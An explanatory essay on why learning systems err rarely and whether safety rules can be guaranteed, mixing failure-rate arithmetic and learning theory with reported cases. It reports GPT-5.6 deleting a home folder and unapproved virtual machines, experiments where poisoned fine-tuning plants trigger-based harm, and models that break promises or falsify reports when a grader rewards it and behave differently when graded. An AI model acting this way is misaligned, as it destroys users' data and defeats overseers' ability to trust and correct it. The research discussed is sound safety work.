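# Why learning systems make occasional mistakes, and whether safety rules can be guaranteed against rare failures

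## What it means for a learning system to break a safety rule

A learning system is a computer system that gets its behaviour from data or rewards rather than from instructions a programmer wrote line by line. Spam filters, chatbots and much of the software in driverless cars are learning systems. As companies let these systems act with less supervision, the people who depend on them want to know whether anyone can promise that a system will never do a certain thing.

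In July 2026, developers complained that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model had irreversibly deleted their files. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, whom Willison (2026) quotes, traced a handful of reports mostly to one situation. The user had given the model full access to the computer, without a sandbox (a sealed-off area that limits what a program can touch) or automatic review of its commands. The model tried to change the setting that points to the user's home folder so that it could create a temporary folder, and then deleted the home folder by mistake. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, OpenAI called such cases extremely rare and added that they should not happen at all. The second standard is stricter, and a company may well fail to meet it even when such cases are extremely rare.

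### Training, use and violations

A learning system acquires its behaviour during training. To train it from examples, developers collect inputs paired with the outputs they want, such as photographs with the names of the objects in them. The system contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters. When the system produces an output for an example, the training program uses a formula to measure how far that output is from the wanted one, then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After many such adjustments, the average error over the examples is small.

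Training from rewards, or reinforcement learning, needs no list of right answers. The system tries an action or a series of actions, a person or a program scores the result, and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI combines the two methods by training on large and varied datasets and then using reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason before it answers.

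To get a model to follow the rule "never delete files without permission", developers can add examples of careful behaviour, give careless deletions a low score, or put the rule into the instructions that the model receives with each task. Neither procedure includes a step where a programmer enters the rule as a command that the machine has to execute, so these measures make a wrongful deletion less likely but do not block it.

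A system is in use once it meets situations that nobody selected for it. Its input distribution is the range of those situations and how often each occurs. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in training or testing and those in use. *Planning for Mistakes*, a chapter of a textbook on building software with machine learning, gives the hypothetical example of a driverless train whose camera system detects adults on the track but overlooks children and unicyclists because the training data contained none. Such gaps are common because organisations often gather training data as a side effect of ordinary business, far from the setting where the system will work, as the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich points out in a quotation in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025).

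A safety rule states what the system must never do or must always do, and a violation is one occasion on which the system breaks it. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) write down a set of constraints, have a language model judge each task for breaches, and report the share of tasks without any. Subtracting that share from one gives the failure rate, which is the probability that one use of the system, drawn from a stated range of uses, ends in a violation. The range has to be stated because the same model can have one failure rate on office work and a much higher one on server maintenance.

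Whether something violates a rule depends on what the rule covers, and intentions need not matter. In another case from OpenAI's records, a user authorised the deletion of three named virtual machines (simulated computers that run on a larger one). GPT-5.6 could not find them, picked three others without asking, and ran a destructive cleanup on those. The user's permission did not cover those machines, so this violates a rule that requires permission for deletions, as does the accidental loss of a home folder.

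### The case for living with rare errors

A common view is that every learning system sometimes errs, so nobody can promise perfection, but that this matters little because a rare error differs in kind from a standing tendency to do the wrong thing. On this view, testing systems before release and recalling faulty ones afterwards can keep rare errors at the level of a nuisance.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, argues in TIME's *Yann LeCun* that nobody in 1960 would have put a thousand people on an untested transatlantic jet, and that airliners became very safe through decades of fine-tuning and careful engineering. Many AI policies follow the same pattern, in which developers build a system, evaluate it, and then either release it or send it back for more work. AI Impacts' *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* calls this the product safety model and disputes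 that it suits AI, because it assumes that the harm from a safety failure comes mostly after release.

Some evidence counts against that assumption. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company tightened its controls on training and evaluation after an incident that grew out of earlier models' work on difficult hacking exercises. Training and evaluation both come before release.

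A rare failure is a violation that occurs in a very small share of uses and does not reflect a stable tendency. A systematic failure recurs whenever certain conditions hold, because of what the system has learned. The July deletions were few, but most happened under the same conditions. A violation can therefore be rare across all uses but much more common under particular conditions.

### One million tasks a day

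Suppose an assistant carries out one million tasks a day, sorting mail, editing documents and tidying folders. Its developers have given it one safety rule, never to delete a user's files without permission, and its failure rate is one in a million.

The expected number of violations per day is the number of tasks, n, times the failure rate, p:

n × p = 1,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1

This is an average over many days. It does not follow that a violation happens every day. For the chance of at least one on a given day, start from the chance that a single task goes well, which is 0.999999. If the tasks are independent of each other, the chance that all million go well is that number multiplied by itself a million times, about 37%. What remains is the chance of at least one violation:

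1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63, or 63%

So more than a third of days have no violations, about as many have exactly one, and roughly a quarter have two or more. Other failure rates give the following results.

| Failure rate | Expected violations per day | Chance of at least one on a given day | Expected violations per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | practically 100% | 36,500 |
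| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 63% | 365 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 9.5% | 36.5 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.365 |

The expected number of violations can stay the same while the probability of at least one changes greatly. Suppose the assistant never fails on ordinary days, but on one day in a thousand a faulty connection to the file store leads it to wipe a thousand users' folders. The chance of any violation on a given day drops from 63% to 0.1%, but this isn't an improvement, because the average is still one violation a day. Multiplying n × p gives the expected number whether or not failures come in clusters, while the 63% figure depends on failures being independent.

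OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and simulated how GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, would have continued them. An automatic monitor flagged 34 of the continuations, or 0.063%, for behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged 73 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, a million tasks a day would produce around 630 flags a day. These flags don't measure how often the deletion rule fails, because they cover not only deleting cloud data without approval but also switching off monitoring and uploading sensitive files. The four cases that OpenAI prints involve credentials, safeguards and permissions. OpenAI also cautions that its employees' tasks differ from those of outside customers. Still, a rate of one in a million is hard to achieve, and the assistant in the example is probably more reliable than real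 ones.

### Four promises

A developer who guarantees that the assistant will keep its rule may be promising any of four things.

The most demanding promise is that no input leads to a violation. If there is a single request, however odd, that would make the assistant delete a file without permission, the promise is false, even if no user ever sends that request. A true promise of this kind would also hold under any distribution shift, because it covers every input. One failed test refutes it, but passing tests cannot establish it unless they cover every possible input. OpenAI reports that in one test, built after training had ended, Astra did not try to get around an automatic reviewer that had blocked a command. The company warns that such a result does not show that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere.

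A weaker promise is that, with high probability, there will be no violation over a stated number of tasks. The formula for the assistant's day applies here too. To have a 99% chance of a full year without a violation, over 365 million tasks, the assistant would need a failure rate of about one in 36 billion. *Learning with catastrophes*, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, uses a goal of this type and defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that it must not happen even once. Christiano wants a learner to do as well as the best available policy that never makes a catastrophic decision. In one version of the problem, the trained system has two scores, its performance in use and its probability of catastrophe in use. The definition needs a judge who can tell which episodes were catastrophic. A person can do that for a weak system, but a powerful one might take catastrophic actions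 that look harmless.

Engineers more often promise that violations will stay below a stated rate. American aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, as Rabanser and colleagues note. George Pappas, who chaired a National Academies committee on machine learning in safety-critical systems, told Frueh that machine-learning researchers may be happy with 95 or 97 percent, while safety engineers want an error rate of one in a billion. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Windows on Theory, 2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak measures reliability in "nines". About one commercial flight in 16 million has a fatal accident, so roughly seven nines (99.99999%) of flights avoid one, a level that took decades to reach. Barak would like AI systems to follow their specifications to as many nines as the stakes require, but says nobody knows how to do this today.

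A promised violation rate can be very low and still allow regular violations. If the assistant matched aviation's safety record, counted per task, it would still wrongly delete somebody's files about every sixteen days. The rate also holds only for the input distribution it was based on, so it can stop holding as soon as a new group of customers arrives.

The remaining promise limits the total damage from violations to a stated amount, without limiting their number. If the file store keeps every deleted file for thirty days, a wrongful deletion may take the user ten minutes to undo, and 365 of those a year are an annoyance spread over many people. If one of the 365 destroys the only copy of a hospital's records, the total damage is far greater. Rabanser and colleagues follow classical risk analysis and multiply the probability of a violation by its average severity. That product is useful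 for comparing systems, but it doesn't limit the total damage, because it relies on an average. They keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide a system that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1%. Capping the total damage requires a limit on the worst single violation and a limit on how many violations can occur before somebody stops the system.

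### The model as an unreliable component

Most engineers who build products around learned models no longer expect the model itself to follow a rule every time. *Planning for Mistakes* recommends treating it as an unreliable component that may err at unknown times for unknown reasons, and designing the rest of the system on that assumption. A driverless train, for example, runs on a fenced track, platform doors stay shut until it has arrived, and pressure sensors keep its own doors from trapping a passenger whom the vision model has missed.

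A companion chapter, *Safety*, uses an example from the engineer Nancy Leveson to show why a better component is sometimes the wrong goal. Thicker walls make a tank of flammable gas less likely to burst, but if it does, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A valve that releases gas in time makes the tank safer even with thinner walls. Similarly, the assistant's developers might improve safety more by keeping thirty days of backups than by doing another round of training. They might also add a shield, a component outside the learned part that checks each action and blocks forbidden ones. In this case, it would refuse any deletion without a recorded permission.

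None of this makes an absolute promise possible for the product as a whole. *Safety* states that nobody can fully guarantee the safety of a nontrivial system, since even a formal proof can rest on wrong assumptions about the system's surroundings, and that practitioners instead try to demonstrate an acceptable level of risk. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, similarly start from the premise that each method for keeping AI systems from causing harm may fail under some conditions, which is why researchers increasingly combine several methods, a strategy known as defence in depth.

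A second layer of protection adds less if it fails on the same occasions as the first. Suppose an assistant handles a million tasks a day and attempts a forbidden deletion once in a million tasks, while a second model that checks it misses one forbidden deletion in a thousand. If the two err independently, a violation gets through once in a billion tasks, or about once in three years. But models trained on the same data tend to make similar mistakes, and if the checker fails on the same requests that mislead the assistant, the rate stays close to one a day.

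## Why learning leaves some mistakes

The simplest reason a well-trained system still makes mistakes is that its training data has gaps, which it shares with other models trained on the same data. Simple arithmetic shows how large these gaps can be.

### Situations the data never contained

Suppose a situation arises in a share p of all tasks, and the developers train on m tasks drawn at random from the same input distribution. The chance that all m tasks miss it follows from the same formula as the chance of a day without violations:

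(1 − p)^m

A situation that occurs in one in 10 million tasks has about a 37% chance of being absent from a training set of 10 million tasks. Ten times as much data would reduce that chance to below 0.005%, but a situation ten times rarer would have about a 37% chance of being absent from the larger set.

A single gap of that size hardly matters, since the assistant would meet the situation about once in ten days. But suppose there are 1,000 such situations, involving, for example, unusual backup programs or folders that two companies share. On average, about 368 of them are missing from the training data, and those missing situations account for 37 tasks a day. If the assistant wrongly deletes files in one of those 37 tasks, it is back at one violation a day, even if it makes no mistakes in the situations it has seen.

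Developers cannot list the situations they have never seen, but they can estimate how often new ones will turn up. The Good-Turing estimate, which goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing, is the share of examples in the data that appear exactly once. To see why it works, take one example out of the data. It is new compared with the rest only if it appeared once. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a margin of error for the estimate. With N examples, it lies within

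1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/N)

of the true value with probability at least 1 − γ. If 5% of 10 million logged tasks are one of a kind, the developers can be 99% sure that the share of future tasks unlike any in the log is 5%, give or take 0.19 percentage points. That is useful to know, but 0.19 percentage points is about 1,900 tasks a day. To guarantee a margin of one in a million by this formula, they would need some 35 trillion examples, or 96,000 years of the assistant's work.

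A learner can respond correctly to a situation it has never seen. People and language models can understand sentences that nobody has written before because these follow the same grammar as familiar ones. How well a learner can generalize this way depends on how many rules it has to choose between.

### A floor under the error rate

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced the standard framework for this question in 1984, known as "probably approximately correct" learning. "Approximately" means that a successful learner may still err on a small share of cases. The word "probably" allows for a small chance that the learner errs more often than that because its training examples were unrepresentative. With finite data, neither the allowed share of errors nor the chance of exceeding it generally shrinks to zero.

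The framework measures the complexity of a class of rules by its Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, d. This is the size of the largest set of situations for which the class contains a rule for every possible combination of yes and no answers. Even if a learner has been given the right answers for all but one of those d situations, both answers are still possible for the last.

Now let one of the d situations be very common, and give each of the others a probability of 1/m. About 37% of the rare ones never appear among m training examples. The learner has to guess on those, and if coin tosses had settled the right answers, it would guess wrong half the time. Its expected error rate is then about:

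(d − 1) × 1/m × 0.37 × 0.5 ≈ 0.18 × (d − 1)/m

This is an average over all possible sets of right answers, so for at least one set the learner does that badly or worse. With a complexity of 10,001 and 10 million examples, the assistant would make about 180 wrong decisions a day. Reducing that to one a day would take about 1.8 billion examples.

The calculation assumes the worst possible input distribution, and real data are usually easier to learn from, so it gives a poor estimate of how often a particular assistant will fail. But it does rule out a general guarantee that some number of examples will bring the error rate to zero whatever users do.

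### Requests that do not settle the answer

More training data does not reduce mistakes when the same request can express two different wishes. Suppose 10,000 users a day tell the assistant to clear out an old project folder, and one in 1,000 wants the files archived rather than deleted. If the assistant always deletes, it commits ten violations a day. Training on more requests with the same wording cannot lower that number, because the wording does not distinguish those ten users from the rest.

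Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, a type of language model common in the 1980s and 1990s that predicts each word from the two words before it. The model makes the same prediction after "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in "out of". If the right endings are "her mind" and "his mind" and both openings are equally common, the model is wrong at least half the time. A model that can use the whole sentence doesn't have this problem.

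Often the missing information is not in the text. A user who asks about phones may mean landlines, and no model can tell that from the question, but the assistant could still avoid the error by asking. Physical uncertainty is harder to remove. In chaotic systems, tiny disturbances grow until they change the outcome, so prediction would require perfectly precise measurements. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* concludes that even arbitrarily high intelligence could not know some important things about the future.

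### The chance in each word

Many language models add randomness when they choose words. At each step the model scores every word in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws the next word at random according to them. The usual conversion uses the exponential function, which is never zero, so every word has some chance of being drawn. The probability of a whole text is the product of these probabilities, so it is also above zero. In principle, the model can therefore produce any finite text, including a command that wipes a disk. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, 2023) notes that such a model must have some positive probability of producing falsehoods.

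A positive probability can be too small to matter. Suppose an assistant gives a million responses a day. If a harmful command has ten words and each has a 1% chance, the assistant would produce it about once in 100 trillion days. But if only the first word is unlikely, at one in a million, and the rest are nearly certain to follow, the command would appear about once a day. Developers can measure the chance that a request produces such a command, called its elicitation probability, by giving the model the same request many times.

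They can also prevent the model from choosing unlikely words. One common method keeps only the few most probable words at each step and sets the chance of all others to zero. Another always picks the single most probable word. Both methods prevent mistakes caused by an unlucky draw, but they don't help when the model gives the wrong word a high probability. A model that always picks its top word will then repeat the same mistake every time it gets the same request.

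### Why language models guess

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood in a model's output, such as an invented birthday. Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech prove a lower bound on hallucinations that holds even if the training text contains no errors. The bound applies to pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, before developers work on its behaviour.

Their proof uses the model to classify texts as valid or erroneous. It divides all plausible texts into V valid ones and E erroneous ones. The classifier accepts a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. The proof then tests the classifier on a mixture, half of it valid texts drawn as in training and half errors picked uniformly at random.

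When the judge accepts an error, the model gives that text a probability above 1/E, whereas the test contains it with a probability of only 1/(2E). The model therefore produces the error at least twice as often as the test does. When the judge rejects valid texts, the model has given them too little probability. A calibrated model, whose probabilities match actual frequencies, has to place the difference on other low-probability texts. If errors far outnumber valid texts, nearly all of it lands on errors. Adding the two cases gives:

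error rate ≥ 2 × (the judge's error rate) − V/E − δ

Here δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. It is usually small after pretraining, because the training formula penalises a mismatch.

Birthdays are an extreme case of the bound on errors. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and a name gives no clue to which is right. For people whose birthdays are missing from the data, the judge does no better than random guessing, and the bound approaches 100%.

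Combined with the Good-Turing estimate, this gives a rule of thumb. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts correction terms. Even for a perfectly calibrated model, they lower the guaranteed minimum to about 15% with 10 million training examples and about 19% with a billion. Country capitals, by contrast, appear repeatedly in the data, and models rarely get them wrong.

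The file assistant has to handle both kinds of question. Recognizing whether a sentence asks for a deletion mostly takes ordinary English, which models learn well. But whether a particular user still needs a folder called "old" is more like someone's birthday, in that general patterns give little help in predicting it.

A model can escape the bound by giving up calibration and saying "I don't know". Developers can teach this after pretraining, but the usual tests discourage it. If a test awards one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, guessing is always worthwhile. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, the tests set the wrong incentives but do not directly cause hallucinations.

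The effect is large enough to change rankings. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on 4,326 factual questions. The o4-mini model answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but it scored slightly lower on accuracy.

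They also had four leading models answer each question twice and abstain when the two answers disagreed. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from 28% of questions to 9%, but right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%, so the safer version would rank lower on accuracy. They propose stating in each question the penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer loses L points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), which is 50% for a penalty of one point and 90% for nine. At penalties of three and nine points, all four models without the double check scored below zero, the score they would have received for never answering.

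The developers of a file assistant could easily make the same mistake. If they reward finished tasks but not clarifying questions, training will favour deleting files based on a guess.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether giving up calibration is enough to prevent false statements. They work in a simplified world where true statements are rare and the training data offer no clue as to which unseen statements are true. A model that puts any probability on unseen statements will then almost certainly put some on false ones. If the model spreads that probability widely, most of it falls on false statements, because they are more numerous. If it puts most of the probability on one statement, that statement is almost certainly false. More training data alone does not change this. In an experiment with simple models trained on 2,350 customer reviews, the share of outputs that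 judges did not accept as reviews closely followed the share that were new.

The assumption that nothing distinguishes unseen truths from unseen falsehoods is important. It fits facts like birthdays, but a system that has learned to add can handle numbers that were not in its training data. Das and Srivastava themselves suggest that feedback could reduce hallucinations while a model keeps producing new statements.

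### A learner that runs out of mistakes

Some learners that get feedback make only a limited number of mistakes, however long they run. Suppose users let an assistant delete temporary files without asking if the files have reached a minimum age. That age is a whole number of days from 1 to 1,024, but the assistant isn't told which, so there are 1,024 candidate rules.

The halving algorithm keeps a list of all candidates that agree with the feedback so far. For each file, each candidate predicts whether the assistant may delete it, and the algorithm follows the majority. If the majority is wrong, at least half of the candidates were wrong, and the algorithm removes them. After one mistake at most 512 remain, after two at most 256, and after ten only one. The true rule is always correct, so it stays on the list and must be the last one left. Starting with N candidates, the algorithm makes at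 most log₂ N mistakes.

A limit of ten mistakes in total is much stronger than a low failure rate, under which violations keep adding up. The limit also holds under any distribution shift, because it allows the files to arrive in any order, even one an opponent chose to cause trouble. It does not conflict with the d/m bound, which describes a learner that stops learning after m examples.

This limit on mistakes holds only if the true rule is on the list and somebody tells the assistant about each mistake, which a user who never notices the missing file will not do. Even then, the tenth mistake may come after ten years without one. The limit also grows with the number of rules on the list. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters can represent so many rules that the formula allows up to 16 billion mistakes. If the age limit can be any fraction of a day, an opponent who always picks a file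 whose age is in the middle of the remaining range can force mistakes forever, even though this class has a complexity d of only 1.

Some of these mistakes are harmless, because asking unnecessarily does not break the deletion rule. The assistant could delete a file only when every remaining candidate rule allows it, and ask in all other cases. As long as the true rule is on the list, it would never delete without permission. It might ask up to 1,023 unnecessary questions, since each answer may eliminate just one candidate. When some mistakes are worse than others, researchers often track regret, the total loss compared with a system that had behaved well from the start.

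### Rules that a system can keep

The cautious assistant is a counterexample to the claim that every learning system must sometimes break every rule. A system that refuses all requests is a simpler one, because it never deletes anything. Kalai and colleagues describe a more useful system, which never hallucinates because it answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise replies that it doesn't know.

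A system can follow rules about what it must never do by refusing to act, but refusing can break rules about what it must always do, such as raising an alarm when a patient's heart stops. Many real products have rules of both types, so their developers cannot rely on refusal alone.

Another way to avoid rare mistakes is to test every case. A controller with 20 on-off inputs has 1,048,576 possible input combinations, and a computer that tests 1,000 a second can test them all in under 18 minutes. If the controller's behaviour depends only on those inputs and it passes every test, no untested case remains. With 60 inputs, the same check would take about 37 million years, and an assistant that reads ordinary language has vastly more possible inputs than such a controller.

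### The Alignment Trap

Yao (2025) makes a much broader claim in *The Alignment Trap*, that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible. Yao argues that developers use machine learning because they cannot write down all the rules of a task, yet teaching a system to be safe would require examples that cover all those rules. This argument has some force for an instruction like "avoid harm", but much less for the deletion rule. A shield that blocks any deletion without a recorded permission needs no examples, even though nobody can write down everything involved in looking after a user's files.

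Yao supports the argument with a series of theorems. According to Yao, the safe settings of a network's parameters form a set of measure zero, which means that a randomly chosen point has zero probability of landing in it, just as a random point on a sheet of paper has zero probability of landing on a given line. Training would therefore have to land exactly on that set.

The proof does not establish this. It assigns each setting a safety margin and counts the setting as safe if the margin is at least ε. It then changes a safe setting slightly to lower its margin, and concludes that there are unsafe settings arbitrarily close by. That holds only for settings whose margin is exactly ε. Since the margin is continuous, as the proof itself states, a setting with a margin of 2ε stays safe under any small enough change. It is therefore surrounded by a ball of safe settings, which has positive measure.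 Even if every safe setting had unsafe settings arbitrarily close to it, that would not prove the claim. For example, every irrational number has fractions arbitrarily close to it, but irrational numbers still make up almost all of the number line.

Yao's own experiment also counts against the theorem. Of 50,000 randomly chosen linear policies (simple rules for turning inputs into actions), 186, or 0.372%, had a hazard probability below 1%. If such policies formed a set of measure zero, the sample would almost surely have contained none. Yao takes the result as support for the theorem, and it does suggest that safe policies are rare.

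Another theorem extends the result from perfect safety to any tolerated error rate. Its proof wrongly treats the policies that meet a loose standard as a subset of those that meet a strict one. Every policy with an error rate below 0.1% also has one below 1%, so the policies that meet the strict standard are the subset.

Yao also argues that training will never reach the safe set. Yao takes as axioms both that this set is thin and that training paths miss thin sets, so the proof adds little. Training doesn't move at random, and a directed process can reach a thin set. For example, a marble in a bowl rolls to the lowest point, even though a single point has measure zero.

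A counting argument that safe behaviour is rare has a similar weakness, because it assumes that only one way of answering is safe. With four yes-or-no inputs, there are 16 situations and 65,536 possible ways of answering yes or no in all of them. If only one of these is safe, safe behaviour is very rare, and its share shrinks rapidly as inputs are added. But if a rule forbids "yes" in a single situation, half of the 65,536 ways obey it.

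Some of the theorems describe real difficulties. A dataset probably won't contain a one-in-a-million disaster unless it has roughly a million examples, as the formula for unseen cases implies, although developers can write such examples themselves. Yao also shows that checking an arbitrary system for perfect safety is coNP-complete, which means roughly that every known general method can take exponentially long in the worst case. For some questions about programs, no general method exists at all. But developers don't need a method that works for every system, because they can build a system that is easy to check. Yao lists limiting a system's capability for this purpose as one way forward.

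Yao defends worst-case reasoning by arguing that a powerful system with the wrong goals will seek out the edge cases its developers missed. This is a serious concern, but it applies to systems that have learned to pursue something harmful, and it does not show that every learning system must do so.

### Errors at the edge of competence

A post on the forum LessWrong, *superintelligent ai will make mistakes*, argues that even a superintelligent learner makes mistakes at the edge of its competence. Practical skill comes partly from trying and failing. As a system improves, it stops failing at its old tasks but takes on harder ones, where it is a beginner again.

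One reader replied that experts' errors may not matter much in practice. Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contained a mistake, and people have an overwhelming advantage over chimpanzees in any conflict despite making mistakes. Another reader asked whether knowing more facts lets a learner acquire a skill with fewer failures. It probably does, and a capable learner could also make many of its mistakes in simulations, where they would hurt nobody. If a simulation left out something important, though, the learner would still make some mistakes in the real world.

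Even if the argument is right about mistakes in general, the system will not necessarily break a particular rule. Checking for permission before a deletion is easy compared with reorganising a company's entire archives. A highly capable assistant could organise the archives badly and still ask before deleting anything. The rule is harder to follow when the reorganisation changes what it requires, for instance when two departments own the same files and only one has agreed to the deletion.

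## Telling a rare failure from a systematic one

Two assistants can both have a failure rate of one in a million and still fail in completely different ways. Suppose one of them has the same tiny chance of a wrongful deletion in every task. The other handles ordinary tasks perfectly but deletes the wrong folder whenever a folder's name begins with a space, which happens in one task in a million. The failure rate is a product:

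failure rate = share of tasks with the condition × chance of a violation in those tasks

An assistant whose errors are spread evenly has a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly deleting a folder on every task (1 × 0.000001). An assistant that fails only on folder names with a space fails every time it meets one, but this happens in one task in a million (0.000001 × 1). At a million tasks a day, both wrongly delete about one folder a day. Counting violations gives only the product, so it can't distinguish the two assistants.

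The difference matters when the input distribution shifts. If a popular backup program starts putting a space in front of folder names and 1% of tasks then meet the condition, the assistant with the fixed error deletes 10,000 folders a day, while the evenly unreliable one still deletes one. The fixed error is systematic even when it is rare. It is also easier to repair, because a developer who knows the condition can block it.

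Violations that look rare usually follow one of four patterns: chance errors scattered across all tasks, errors spread across many different unusual situations, the same error whenever a particular trigger is present, or a tendency that appears only when there is no sign of anyone checking.

### Chance errors and the long tail

Chance errors come from the randomness in how a model picks its words. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) includes an extreme case. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was asked the same question about being disconnected many times, and it switched between the two options on almost every run. When the wrong option is very unlikely, the same randomness produces a violation only once in a great many runs, so running the task again usually goes well.

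A long tail is a large number of situations that are each rare. Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving cars for about 30 years, defines an edge case in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* as anything under-represented in the training data, even if it is common in the world. An edge case can be a new combination of ordinary things. For example, a car should stop at a stop sign on a fixed pole and then drive on, even if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole. But if a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign.

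Suppose the assistant fails in 1,000 such situations, each of which arises once in a billion tasks. Together they cause one violation a day. After a year the developers have seen about 306 of the situations, most of them only once, so the violations in the log look unrelated. If the developers fix each situation after its first violation, about 694 remain, and the assistant still deletes a folder roughly every 35 hours. Koopman adds that training on an edge case does not always fix it, as one robotaxi company found with school buses.

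### Errors with a trigger

A systematic error recurs when some cue is present. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, produced such errors on purpose. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. After training, the model never gave a harmful answer to "How do I make a quick buck?" When they added "in the maritime industry", 4.3% of its answers were harmful, as were 8.7% of its answers to a question about being bored on a fishing trip.

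In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary helpful conversations and insecure code. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to standard questions were harmful, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. But when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the code in training, 22.3% of answers were harmful with only 20% insecure code. Further training on 10,000 harmless examples did not remove the effect of such cues.

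These experiments are small and artificial, as Dubiński and colleagues acknowledge. But bad examples in real training data are also diluted with good ones, so the same thing could happen by accident. The results also show that a trigger doesn't always cause a violation. More than nine in ten answers about the fishing trip were harmless, so a tester who asked only once would probably have noticed nothing.

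### Behaviour that depends on being graded

The hardest tendency to find is one that disappears during tests. Reinforcement learning can produce such a tendency because it trains a model on scores that a grader, usually a program, gives to the model's actions. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Models of either kind behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

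Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell rare failures from systematic ones in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They wrote thousands of fictitious articles, memos and other documents about what different parties prefer, then trained two copies of a model on opposite versions. In one version, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other, these preferences are swapped. The model is reward-seeking to the extent that the two copies' behavior differs in the direction of the grader's supposed preference.

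The contrast is necessary because a model that learns only about the grader's preferences might infer that users share them. Stating the preferences in the prompt would not work well either. GPT-5.5, for example, treated such a prompt as a test and chose the code style that users preferred.

The researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one training run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but needed it to finish the work. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents described a grader that rewards finished tasks, and 9% if they described one that rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. A second task, about falsifying reports,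 gave a similar result.

They also tested harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code, on four saved versions. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence rose during training, while the relative influence of users, OpenAI's leadership and European law changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later versions simply absorbed the documents better.

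The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and training on the documents may have had side effects. Højmark and colleagues argue that a reward-seeking model becomes unreliable once oversight ends, because it no longer has a grader's preference to follow. This is plausible, but the promise-breaking figures do not test it directly, because the experiment varied what the grader rewards, not whether anyone was watching.

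Reading a model's written reasoning would not reliably expose the tendency. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading.

### One error, many bad decisions

A learner that makes few mistakes in the mathematical sense can still do a lot of damage. In *Handling adversarial errors* (2016), Paul Christiano points out that a bound on mistakes counts only those that give the learner a bad score, so it doesn't limit bad decisions that are never scored.

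A frozen system, which developers train for a month and then release without further learning, has no such limit. If training left an ambiguity unresolved, the system can make the same wrong decision for as long as it is in use.

Now suppose the system keeps learning, but people review only 1% of its decisions, chosen at random. On average, it makes 99 bad decisions before somebody corrects one. A limit of ten mistakes becomes about 1,000 bad decisions. If the assistant meets its trigger once a day, it deletes folders for an average of 100 days before the first correction, with a 5% chance of continuing for more than 300 days.

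Random review can be much less effective than that. Christiano imagines asking a learner whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is even or odd. To check the answer, a program asks the same question about 1 to 4,000 and 4,001 to 8,000, and rewards the learner if the three answers are consistent. It then picks one half at random, splits it, and continues until it reaches a claim about a single number, which a person checks.

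If every answer at the bottom is right and every set of three answers fits together, the answer at the top must be right. But suppose the learner wrongly treats 1 as a prime and makes no other mistake. The lower half has 550 primes and the upper half has 457, so the total is 1,007 and the correct answer is "odd". The learner counts 551 in the lower half and 1,008 in total, and answers "even". Its three answers still fit together, because it answers "odd" for both halves and two odd numbers add up to an even one.

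Only the check on the number 1 can catch the error, and the program reaches that check in about one round in 8,000. In every other round it rewards a wrong answer, so the learner gives around 8,000 wrong answers before a single false belief is corrected.

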